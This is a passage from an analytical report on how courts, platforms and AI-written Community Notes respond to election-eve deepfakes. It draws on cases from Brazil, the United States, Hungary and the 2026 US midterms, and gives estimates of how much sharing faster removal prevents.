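| India, platforms, 2026 | The platform receives an order | 3 hours |
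| France, 2018 | The judge receives a complaint | 48 hours to rule |
| Taiwan | The platform receives a candidate's request, after a police examination | 2 days |
| Buenos Aires court, May 2025 | X receives the order | 2 hours |

Except possibly under Brazil's 2026 rule, the removal deadline never runs from the moment the fake is posted. In the hospital clip example, the campaign hears of the fake at 21:30. Suppose its lawyers file a complaint at 22:00 and the judges work as fast as those in Buenos Aires. The judges would then sign an order at about 01:50. By that time, about 48 per cent of all sharing would have happened, under the model in which sharing has a half-life of 6.25 hours. A platform that used all of a one-hour deadline would remove the clip after 53 per cent of the sharing, and one that used all of a three-hour deadline, after 62 per cent.

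Cutting the deadline from three hours to one therefore reduces the total by about 9 per cent, and probably by less in practice because people are asleep. The hours before the order account for five times as much. That period is also harder to shorten by law, since no statute can make a campaign notice a clip in a group it doesn't belong to.

Brazil has tried to get fakes detected and reported faster. The 2026 resolution requires platforms to give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report violations, and lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities for forensic help. In August the TSE and Google launched a tool to track AI material that misuses politicians' identities, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para proteger candidatos de deepfakes* (2026). The tool could find a cloned face soon after upload, but only where it can search.

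### Brazil's rules in October 2026

Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports a study that found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent rise in 2026, before the campaign had ended. The growth could reflect more fakes, clearer rules or more lawyers who know how to file complaints.

Judges did not always use their strongest powers. In an August case, the TSE ordered the removal of one post and barred its republication without the required AI notice. It declined, for the time being, to order automatic blocking, general removal or a warning to other platforms, because it wanted to leave room for political criticism. It distinguished criticism, which expresses a judgement, from a factual accusation that can be checked. This approach is sensible when a court has a few weeks, but in the last two days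 before a vote, removing one post leaves every other copy online until someone finds it.

On Wednesday 21 October, four days before the runoff, Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, ordered the suspension of 20 posts against Lula. Lula's campaign had complained of an organised effort to share deepfakes. The order covered posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three members of Congress who supported him, and barred all four from posting the messages again, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). In its complaint, the campaign cited 32 profiles with 1.4 million followers between them and said that anonymous posts were creating a false impression that voters widely rejected Lula.

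This weakens the idea that bans at least restrain identifiable politicians. The order named a presidential candidate and sitting legislators, who had far more to lose than an anonymous troll. The permanent ban on deepfakes had applied to them throughout the campaign. They may have thought the posts were legal, and the urgent order was not a final ruling. Because they were identifiable, the judge could more easily forbid a repeat.

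By Saturday 24 October, the day before the runoff, the court had also barred Marçal and the congressman Nikolas Ferreira from making false posts until the vote, with a fine of $20,000 for each one (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*). Setting a fine in advance can work faster than ordering a post removed after it appears. But it also makes politicians guess what a judge will call false, and they have no time to appeal before the vote.

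The dates of these orders show when the judges acted but not how quickly the platforms complied. Measuring that would require knowing when each post went up, when the platform received the order and when the post disappeared. The resolution requires platforms to write compliance plans with measurable indicators, and TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set out the details in July. If the indicators include these three times and the court publishes them, Brazil could have the best evidence anywhere on whether removal deadlines work.

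The rules also restricted legitimate campaigning. Under the resolution, if a campaign had not declared an existing online channel with its candidacy, it had to register the channel and wait 48 hours before using it. In mid-October, Nunes Marques let a pro-Lula group created by the congressman André Janones return, and the judges then unanimously dropped the wait for the period between the two rounds (Mendes, 2026, *Após caso 'Exército do Lula', TSE derruba prazo de 48h*). The rounds were only three weeks apart, so a two-day wait was a substantial part of the remaining campaign.

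That same month the court forbade Meta to restrict the delivery of posts about Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. A platform in Brazil could therefore be liable for leaving a fake up and could also breach an order by holding back lawful posts about the same candidates. Moderators have to read posts carefully to meet both demands, and a late fake doesn't leave them time to do that.

Penalties can take much longer than removal. In May 2026 the TSE (2026) rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, and confirmed that a fine applied to a deepfake from that race. The decision came 19 months after the first round, too late to affect that election, though it may influence the next campaign.

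### Why American courts have resisted

The United States has dozens of state laws on election deepfakes, and California's were among the most ambitious. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then running for president, to mock her as an incompetent "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such videos illegal. He signed two laws that September.

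One law, AB 2839, let people sue anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed materially deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment in the 120 days before an election. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content within 72 hours of a report. Kohls sued, and the social network X later joined the challenge to AB 2655.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He struck down AB 2655 because he found it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post.

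In his free-speech analysis, the judge first found that the law singled out speech by its content. A state can restrict political speech in that way only if it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means available. False speech does not automatically lose First Amendment protection, as the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals. California could protect candidates in ways that silenced less speech, such as defamation claims and public rebuttals. The law's exception for labelled parody also burdened speech, because the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

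Public rebuttal works well months before a vote but much less well the night before. In Mills v. Alabama, Justice Black also worried about late charges going unanswered, but his remedy was to allow more speech, and he did not suggest that a state could ban the charges.

California's law would have been easier to defend with a 72-hour window like Brazil's instead of its 120-day one. A ban limited to the final weekend would restrict far less speech and cover the period when rebuttal is least effective. It might still fail in court, because it would also restrict comedians, and American judges have rarely accepted that political speech deserves less protection just before an election.

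Slow enforcement has also counted against such laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because a complaint might not be resolved until after the election. The accused could spend the last weeks of a campaign answering an official inquiry, and someone could file a complaint just to cause this. If the ruling comes after the vote, the law mainly affects the people investigated rather than protecting voters from late lies.

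Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the person's consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election, during set periods before conventions and voting. Kohls challenged that law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it, without deciding whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law, so he was not at risk under it, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The state had offered an expert's statement as evidence that rebuttal works poorly against deepfakes, but she excluded it because it cited articles that an AI system had invented. X challenged the law separately that April.

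### A narrower law against lies about voting

A law limited to lies about voting procedures would have a better chance of being upheld. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing in polling places but remarked that it did not doubt a state's power to forbid messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. The remark is not binding because it was not part of the holding, but it fits the reasoning in Alvarez. A false polling date causes a definite harm, the loss of a vote, and a court can identify the lie without judging anyone's politics.

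Minnesota already has a law against spreading information that one knows to be false in order to stop others from voting. The law covers the 60 days before an election and applies whether the message is a cloned voice or a printed card.

The prosecution of Douglass Mackey shows why a specific law matters. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Mackey posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. People texted the number shown from at least 4,900 phone numbers. Federal prosecutors had no law aimed at this kind of deception, so they charged him under an old civil-rights statute against conspiracies to deprive people of their rights. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The court did not need to decide whether the First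 Amendment protected the posts.

A narrow law could also work faster, because judges can check the claim against a public record, as the Buenos Aires court did with its list of candidates. A state could extend a law on voting procedure to false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, as Canada has done with its ban. The law would then cover the Macri video and the fake Irish bulletin about Catherine Connolly.

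The hospital clip would still be legal under that law. The candidate could deny it at 21:31 and sue for defamation later, but no court would hear the claim before the polls closed.

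## What do platforms do in the last days of a campaign, and does it help?

A platform can act on the hospital clip without waiting for a court, because it enforces its own rules. Before important elections, the largest companies adopt a surge protocol, a set of temporary measures that tightens those rules and adds staff for a few weeks. Some of these measures speed up correction or removal, while others only reduce how many people see the fake in the meantime.

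| Measure | Stage it shortens | Effect on the hospital clip |
|---|---|---|
| Election operations team | Noticing and platform action | Staff may find a public copy before anyone reports it, and someone is awake at 01:15 |
| Priority reporting channel for authorities and fact-checkers | Platform action | The report skips the ordinary queue |
| Limits on resharing | None | Fewer people hear the clip while the reporter checks it |
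| Lower ranking of unverified posts | None, but the platform can act before verification ends | Fewer people see the clip in their feeds from the first report onwards |
| Halt to new political advertising | None | Nobody can pay to promote the clip, or a denial |

TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 describes how, before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October, the company brought specialists from several safety teams into a "Mission Control Centre" and monitored election keywords and accounts. Such a team can't see a clip that circulates only in private groups.

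Suppose a priority channel cut the moderator's response to the newspaper article from three hours to one, so that the clip came down at 02:15 instead of 04:15. Under the model in which sharing has a half-life of 6.25 hours, that would prevent 50 per cent of all sharing instead of 40. At 22:30, an hour after the campaign first heard of the clip, 76 per cent of the sharing was still to come. Restricting the clip then could have prevented much more sharing than removing it quickly after verification, but the platform would have been holding back a recording that might be genuine.

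Limits on resharing can apply to every post, so platforms don't have to judge individual posts. In a simple cascade model, if each share of a post leads to 0.8 more, the post gets five shares in all. If a confirmation screen stops one share in eight, 0.8 becomes 0.7 and the total falls by a third, to 3.3. The screen would also slow a newspaper's correction in the same way.

### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

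The best evidence on surge protocols still comes from the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, when Facebook introduced emergency "break the glass" measures. One of them, the "virality circuit breaker", was supposed to slow the viral spread of misinformation, and others changed how the news feed ranked posts.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traces about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. The team of academics and Meta employees looked most closely at the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated false. They used public sources to work out when the emergency measures were in force. The table gives the average number of reshares for posts with at least 100 reshares.

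| Period | Emergency measures | Rated false | Political | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When the measures began, the average for false posts fell by 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for political posts and 2 per cent for all posts. The number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90 per cent between July and the start of December, and their daily views fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the vote.

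Much of that decline came before 9 October, so the emergency measures can't explain all of it. González-Bailón's team argue that ordinary moderation had also been getting stricter, since interest in politics was not falling in the months before a close presidential election. Their best evidence that the emergency measures had an effect comes from December, a quiet month for politics, when Facebook withdrew them and the number of widely shared false posts rose about tenfold.

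The measures worked less well against a sudden rush of new claims. Views of false posts jumped the day after the vote, as allegations of fraud spread. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that either the measures didn't suit those claims or moderators couldn't keep up with them. An election-eve fake is also new to moderators, so how little false content spread in late October may be weak evidence of how Facebook would have handled one. The study also counts a post as false only if fact-checkers rated it false, so it misses any late fake they didn't check.

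Another study, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), estimates a much smaller effect from the ranking changes. In its data on views of news links, the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after the election. The two results are compatible, because people wrote most of the false posts themselves and most such posts contained no link. Data on links could therefore miss most of the change.

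Bagchi and colleagues challenged a well-known experiment that seemed to show that Facebook's everyday ranking filtered out misinformation. Between September and December 2020, researchers gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal one. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the normal feed. But Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to that feed during the experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

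Neither study can show which measure worked, because Facebook introduced many of them at the same time and applied them to everyone, leaving no comparison group. Meta has not published the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes, and it refused the academics' request for more details even though its own staff were co-authors.

One experiment did come close to isolating a single measure. During the 2020 campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*). The volunteers saw less political news, but the researchers detected no change in their beliefs or opinions. This is discouraging for resharing limits as a way to change minds in general, but the experiment did not test whether they would keep one damaging fake from voters on the last evening.

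The evidence for halting advertisements is weaker still. Facebook stopped accepting new political advertisements shortly before the 2020 vote. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2020) summarises research finding that false claims about voting spread mainly through ordinary posts and that political advertisements were largely accurate.

In 2020, a Facebook user's feed contained little except advertisements and posts from friends, groups and pages the user followed, so false posts depended on long chains of reshares to spread. Platforms now recommend more posts from strangers, and a limit on resharing does not slow those recommendations.

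### What has changed since 2025

In 2020, when a partner fact-checking organisation rated a post false, Facebook automatically labelled it, reduced its visibility and applied the label to matching posts. Facebook also reduced the visibility of everything published by pages and groups that repeatedly shared false posts.

In April 2025, Meta replaced these partnerships in the United States with community notes, which don't reduce a post's distribution. An American fact-checker can still publish a finding at 01:15, but Facebook no longer restricts the post or its copies in response. The change lengthens the platform-action stage and probably also the wait for a visible correction on contested political claims.

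The main change in the EU is that Google and Meta have stopped carrying political advertisements there. They chose to withdraw rather than adapt to a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025. Google finished withdrawing on 22 September and Meta on 6 October. TikTok had already banned political advertising worldwide in 2019.

The halt on political advertising, which used to last a few days, is therefore permanent in the EU. Candidates there cannot buy advertisements on Facebook or YouTube to deny a fake, but someone willing to break the rules can still try to promote one. How widely it is shown depends on how quickly the platform notices. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed 8,733 advertisements in Ireland under its political-advertising rules, after they had been shown 79.4 million times. Ireland elected a president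 in that period, but the total includes advertisements unrelated to the vote.

### How the European system works

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they pose to elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission alone enforces this duty. Its election guidelines recommend ways to meet it, including measures against disinformation, manipulated content and foreign interference, and cooperation with national authorities.

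NMHH's *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026) shows that national regulators have a smaller role. NMHH, the Hungarian media authority, can pass a complaint to a platform but can't order it to remove a post. In February 2026 the Budapest branch of Fidesz, then the ruling party, posted an AI video in which a girl waits for her father, a soldier, while his captors execute him. People asked NMHH to intervene, and it replied that it had no power over content on foreign platforms. Many users also reported the video to Facebook, but it was still online when NMHH published its report in May.

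The rapid response system is separate and operates under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments that became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025. Platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed up can activate the system for a particular vote. A fact-checker who finds a suspicious post then alerts the platform directly, and the platform decides what to do under its own rules. This shortens the time the platform takes to act, but someone still has to notice and check the post. A local newspaper outside the system would have to use the ordinary reporting form or find a member to pass its report on.

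The 44 signatories to the EU's system for combating online disinformation activated it on 16 March 2026, before Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April, according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. It was due to run until a week after the vote.

Use of the system varies widely. TikTok received one alert for the Dutch election, about content that broke its AI rules. TikTok removed 324 videos under those rules during the campaign, and 17 during the Czech campaign earlier that autumn. Other groups report outside the system. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, found 735 TikTok accounts posing as parties or candidates in five elections in 2024 and 2025, and TikTok removed 78.9 per cent of them after the group's reports.

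### The Hungarian vote of April 2026

The fullest public record of platforms' responses comes from Hungary, where Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán's Fidesz. Two members of the rapid response system, the research institute Political Capital and the fact-checking site Lakmusz, kept count of what they reported. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The Enforcement Gap*.

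| Platform | Reported by | Items | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Political Capital | 1,739 posts, advertisements and other items | 73% |
| Meta | Lakmusz | 86 links | 77% |
| Google | Political Capital | 15 advertisements | None |
| TikTok | Political Capital | 105 accounts | None |

Meta usually responded in under a day. On election day it took one to two hours, much faster than the almost 12 hours it took to remove the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland six months earlier. But Political Capital recorded no activity by Meta at weekends apart from election day, which was a Sunday. If that was true on Saturday 11 April, a fake posted that morning could have circulated all day before anyone at Meta looked at a report of it.

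Google left up 15 advertisements that promoted a government petition and were nearly identical to ones Meta had removed. Google didn't reply to the reports. TikTok found no violations among 105 accounts that researchers suspected of working together, and didn't explain how it had checked.

TikTok did act on networks it found itself. According to NMHH, in November 2025 TikTok removed 95 fake pro-Fidesz accounts with a combined 131,342 followers. In March 2026 it removed two networks, one hostile to Tisza and one to Fidesz, with 1,698 followers in total. The later networks may have had fewer followers because TikTok caught them sooner, or because less skilled people ran them. TikTok also banned more than 300 accounts for impersonating candidates and officials, according to The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow*.

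X and Microsoft discussed their election measures and reporting channels with NMHH before the campaign. By mid-May, X, Microsoft, Meta and Google had not published figures comparable to TikTok's on covert networks in the Hungarian campaign.

Enforcement of the advertising ban was patchy. EDMO, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, found in *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) that political advertising on Meta's platforms had fallen but that advertisers repeatedly broke the ban. Over Christmas a pro-government group paid to promote an AI video of a "Tisza Santa Claus" handing out harmful presents, and the video reached at least 1.9 million users. According to *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), Meta classified the advertisements as political only after they had stopped running.

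Voltsichina and colleagues followed four anonymous Facebook pages that aimed 662 advertisements at a constituency with about 76,000 voters. One page promoted realistic AI videos about the horrors of war. Meta removed one of the 70 advertisements that page launched in January, 175 of the 233 in February and 65 of the 76 in March. Measured by the share of advertisements removed, enforcement improved a great deal.

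But removing an advertisement did not remove the video. In late February Meta took down ten advertisements for a film about a soldier and his widow. On 28 February, the day the last one disappeared, the same film reappeared as an advertisement on a page created the day before. It ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 users, about as many as the constituency had voters, though some of those users probably lived elsewhere.

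Another page, which used cartoon videos to attack the Tisza candidate, advertised without a break for 50 days. In 111 of the 116 cases where one of its advertisements ended, a new one for the same video appeared that day or the next. Some of the 116 may have expired rather than been removed, as Meta's public archive doesn't always distinguish the two. On 8 April, four days before the vote, 17 advertisements for one video were running at once, so removing one would have left 16 in place.

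A surge protocol that handles reports one at a time is poorly suited to this, however quickly it works. In 2020 Meta was already matching copies of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so it could presumably have matched identical advertisements in 2026. That would probably have helped more than cutting its response time from a day to an hour.

### The US midterms of November 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's election duties or the rapid response system, so each company decided for itself what to do for the midterms. Their standing American rules already differed from those in Europe. Meta and Google still sold political advertisements to American campaigns, and both Meta and X relied on community notes in the United States. TikTok's worldwide ban on political advertising also applied there.

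These rules left more of the response to other users and the people a fake targeted. A campaign could buy advertisements to deny a fake, which it couldn't do on Facebook in Hungary. A priority channel for authorities ought to work well against claims like the polling-day rumour about fraudulent ballots in Houston, which the FBI could deny at once.

No one has yet independently measured how the platforms' emergency measures affected the midterms. Doing so would require knowing when each measure began and how many people saw false posts before and after. The main study of 2020 took four years to appear and depended on data that only Meta held. Since 2022, Meta has not updated the news-link data that Bagchi and colleagues used.

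### Mistakes and political pressure

The faster a platform acts, the more often it will restrict something legitimate. TikTok removed 264,409 advertisements in the EU under its political-advertising rules in the second half of 2025. Advertisers appealed against 863 of these removals and won 379 of the appeals, or 44 per cent. The overall error rate is probably much lower, since advertisers with a good case are more likely to appeal. But an appeal won after the vote comes too late to help a campaign in that election.

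Platforms also choose the wrong remedy. Lakmusz asked Meta to label AI videos of politicians on three pages. Meta removed two of the pages and did nothing about the third.

Reducing a post's ranking carries the most serious risk, because the poster may never find out. If the hospital recording were genuine, a platform that limited its reach on the last evening would protect the candidate until the polls closed.

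Politicians have also accused the European system of censorship. Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called its activation a "Facebook blockade" and interference on Magyar's behalf, according to XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA's hunt for so-called disinformation in Hungary* (2026) objected that some groups allowed to flag posts receive EU money. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) argued that the Commission uses supposedly voluntary codes to make platforms suppress lawful speech.

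EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next* replied that the platforms, not the flaggers, make every moderation decision. EDMO has an interest in this argument because its Hungarian branch includes Political Capital and Lakmusz, but the Hungarian figures support its claim. Google removed nothing that Political Capital reported, TikTok rejected its referral, and Meta left about a quarter of the items up.

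The money is still a fair concern. The groups choose which posts to report, and the published totals don't show how many of the 1,739 items favoured each party. A company may also find it hard to ignore a flagged post when the Commission can fine it for failing to reduce election risks. NMHH says the Commission takes no part in the system's exchanges, but Voltsichina and colleagues say it activates and coordinates the system. Publishing every alert after the vote, with the platform's decision and the time it took, would help outsiders judge the system's speed and fairness.

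### When the measures end

Facebook's figures for December 2020 suggest that temporary measures stop working when a company withdraws them. That hardly matters for a fake like the hospital clip, because a rebound a month later comes after the vote.

How long safeguards last after the vote matters much more for lies about the count, which can outlast the campaign. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some Facebook employees said the company dropped its 2020 safeguards to protect its growth. Facebook took new emergency measures after a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, nine weeks after the vote. Hungary's rapid response system was due to close one week after that country's vote.

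## Can corrections be written faster, or issued in advance?

Before a vote, platforms usually act only after someone has noticed a suspicious post and worked out what is wrong with it. In Hungary, two organisations did much of that work. AI can now do part of it, and since September 2025 X has let developers run automated accounts that research posts and write community notes. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees.

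### How AI accounts write notes

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X, describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

1. A new AI account writes 50 trial notes. X's software checks that their links work, that they are not abusive and that they address the post's claim without adding opinion.
2. X sends the account posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. New accounts get about 430 heavily queried posts a day. Those with a good record can choose from about 24,000, some of which only one user has queried.
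3. The account searches the web, drafts a note and cites a source. X's own AI writer can decline if it finds no adequate source.
4. Raters see the note with a label saying that AI wrote it, and X applies the same rule as for human notes.

Accounts whose notes raters approve more often may submit more of them, up to 500 a day. X's own writer also checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, so that raters don't waste time on them.

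In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, evaluated the first seven months of AI-written notes. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4 per cent of all notes. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. The gap was wider on political posts, where X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human notes.

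Some of that advantage comes from what the accounts are allowed to write. An AI account can only submit notes saying that a post is misleading, whereas about 18 per cent of human notes say that a post is not misleading. In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an AI account wrote notes on 1,597 posts, and raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all judged them more favourably than human notes on the same posts. X nevertheless displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. Where a post had both kinds, two-thirds of the human notes had come first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. The AI's advantage was also small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, the subject most relevant to deepfakes.

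AI has since taken over much of the writing. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed. Miller and colleagues say AI accounts helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86 per cent in a year. *Briefing* (2026), by the election-rumour researcher Renée DiResta and two colleagues, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55 per cent of the notes rated helpful in September. DiResta calculates that raters approve about 9 per cent of those accounts' notes, counting the ones X deletes. That is half of R Street's figure for AI notes, although the two figures may not count deleted notes in the same way.

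This concentration matters on the eve of a vote. X created community notes partly to avoid deciding for itself what counted as misinformation, but most of the corrections its users now see start with its own software. Human raters can reject those notes, but they can't approve a correction that nobody has written.

### Why faster writing leaves the wait

R Street found that notes by AI accounts took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One note in ten waited about 45 hours. The delay comes from the volunteers who rate notes, and they don't rate AI-written notes any faster.

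AI writers also have to wait for users to question a post. Half of the posts in X's largest feed were more than three hours old when they got there, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. If someone had posted the hospital clip on X at 20:00, it would typically have entered that feed at about 23:05. A note written at once and rated in the median time would have appeared at about 05:05, three hours before the polls opened. Without AI, the note would have appeared at 11:18, after the usual lag of about 15 hours.

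Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only for notes that get a verdict. Still, under the model of lateness, a note at 05:05 prevents about 17 per cent of all sharing instead of 8. Even if an AI account wrote the note the moment the clip appeared, six hours of rating would limit the reduction to about 24 per cent.

More notes could also make the queue for ratings longer. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, and estimated that raters would approve 6,193 of them if they reviewed them all. That estimate assumes these notes are as good as the ones with enough ratings. It may be too high, since the most common complaint about rejected AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. R Street suggests showing raters notes from writers with good records first, and adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than people's.

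In mid-October 2026, 88 per cent of notes were still waiting for ratings, a share that DiResta says has barely changed in three years. Shortly before the midterms, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that X had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of the false election claims NewsGuard examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted some of the claims.

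### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed in November 2026 to change how X selects notes. X's main scoring formula asks how much more helpful raters found a note than their usual generosity and viewpoint would predict. It then pulls the score towards zero, as though every note had started with about nine ratings of no help at all. For a note with *k* ratings, the average excess must reach:

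0.40 × (1 + 9/k)

The threshold is 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.44 with 100. A note can therefore have good enough ratings and still wait because it has too few of them. Among 529,847 waiting notes that met X's other main conditions, 34 per cent were in this position. Of those at least six months old, 44 per cent had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

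Under the proposed rule, X would compare a new note with notes it had already published. The comparison ignores the subject and uses eight measurements, four for each of the two camps into which X's software sorts raters. They are the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with the most marked viewpoints. X would publish a note if it passed four tests:

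- It does at least as well on all eight measurements as five notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rejected did at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support equals roughly eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass after one more rating, as hostile as the system allows, from either camp.

Suppose five published notes each had six supporters in one camp and five in the other, plus one rating from each camp as hostile as the system allows. A note on the hospital clip with no opposition and seven equally enthusiastic and varied supporters in each camp could qualify at once, because one hostile rating would still leave it no worse than those five. X's present formula might require more ratings first.

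Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 real notes from November 2025 to August 2026.

| | X's decisions | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Published only by this system | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Published first, among notes that both published | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Random raters' approval of notes only this system published | 86.5% | 85.8% |

X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen contributors. Their ratings are a fairer test because these contributors did not come across the post themselves. They rated the two sets of disputed notes about equally and the notes that both systems published higher, at 92.0 per cent.

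The rule recovers 75.4 per cent of X's own choices, and used alongside X's system it would raise the number of published notes by 39 per cent. But the median lead was only 0.9 hours, which on a 15-hour lag prevents roughly another 1 per cent of a post's sharing. The average lead was 9.3 hours because the slowest notes gain much more. A note that appears after a day and a half instead of three would still come too late on the eve of a vote.

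Earlier publication also lets more mistakes through. About a third of the added notes would fail the rule once all their ratings were in. The replay suggests that one established account could suppress fewer of the notes it targeted than under X's system (5.6 per cent, compared with 24.4), but that five accounts working together could get more of their chosen notes published (17.7 per cent, compared with 4.0). A candidate's supporters would need to get only one note published on the last evening of a campaign to put "this recording is fake" under a genuine recording. The replay can't show how raters would behave once a note was public.

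### The Los Angeles count

A fast note also needs something true to cite. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded the new totals for some candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, sixty seconds before it loaded Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass did.

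*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined how AI handled a rumour about the vote count that was based on a genuine screenshot. X has a tool that drafts notes for experienced contributors to edit. Under a post with 2.9 million views, its draft said that results showed a batch in which Pratt gained no votes while others did. The tool had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but had not checked whether Pratt had received no votes. The draft later became accurate. Grok at first called the result anomalous, while allowing that the data might be incomplete, and clearly disputed the claim only after it could find corrections online. Some users then wrote notes whose only evidence was that Grok had called the post correct.

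No notes were displayed, so none of these errors reached readers that way. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, and nearly all had plenty of ratings, but raters from opposing camps did not agree. Publishing by precedent would probably not have helped, since it also requires support from both camps and little opposition.

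The first hour is the worst time to ask an AI about a new event. Anything it can look up was written before the event or by people repeating the rumour, and the few who know what happened have not yet published. DiResta ran into this again while building an AI writer for the midterms, as she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials are busy running the election on polling day, and when one does explain an incident, it may be on Facebook, where a person can read it but the bot can't. The bot then has to wait for a reporter to repeat the explanation elsewhere.

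X's engineers have allowed for evidence that appears after a post does. If their note writer first handles a post within 45 minutes of its publication, it may try again after a 45-minute delay, and it reconsiders published notes after one and three hours. For the hospital clip, even a perfect writer would find no evidence at 20:05. The first source it could cite is the candidate's denial at 21:31, and the first independent check is the newspaper's article at 01:15.

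### Warning people before they see the lie

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or a deceptive technique, before they meet it. Psychologists also call it inoculation, because people see a weakened example of the technique with an explanation of how it works.

In the best-known field experiment, published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues worked with Google's Jigsaw unit and paid to show Americans short YouTube videos about manipulative techniques, such as emotional language and false choices between two options. Within a day, some viewers and a control group answered one question that tested whether they could spot the technique. Across about 22,000 responses, people who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. A later Instagram experiment by van der Linden and colleagues used a 19-second video about emotional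 manipulation. Viewers did 21 points better than a control group at spotting it in a headline, and the researchers still detected an effect five months later.

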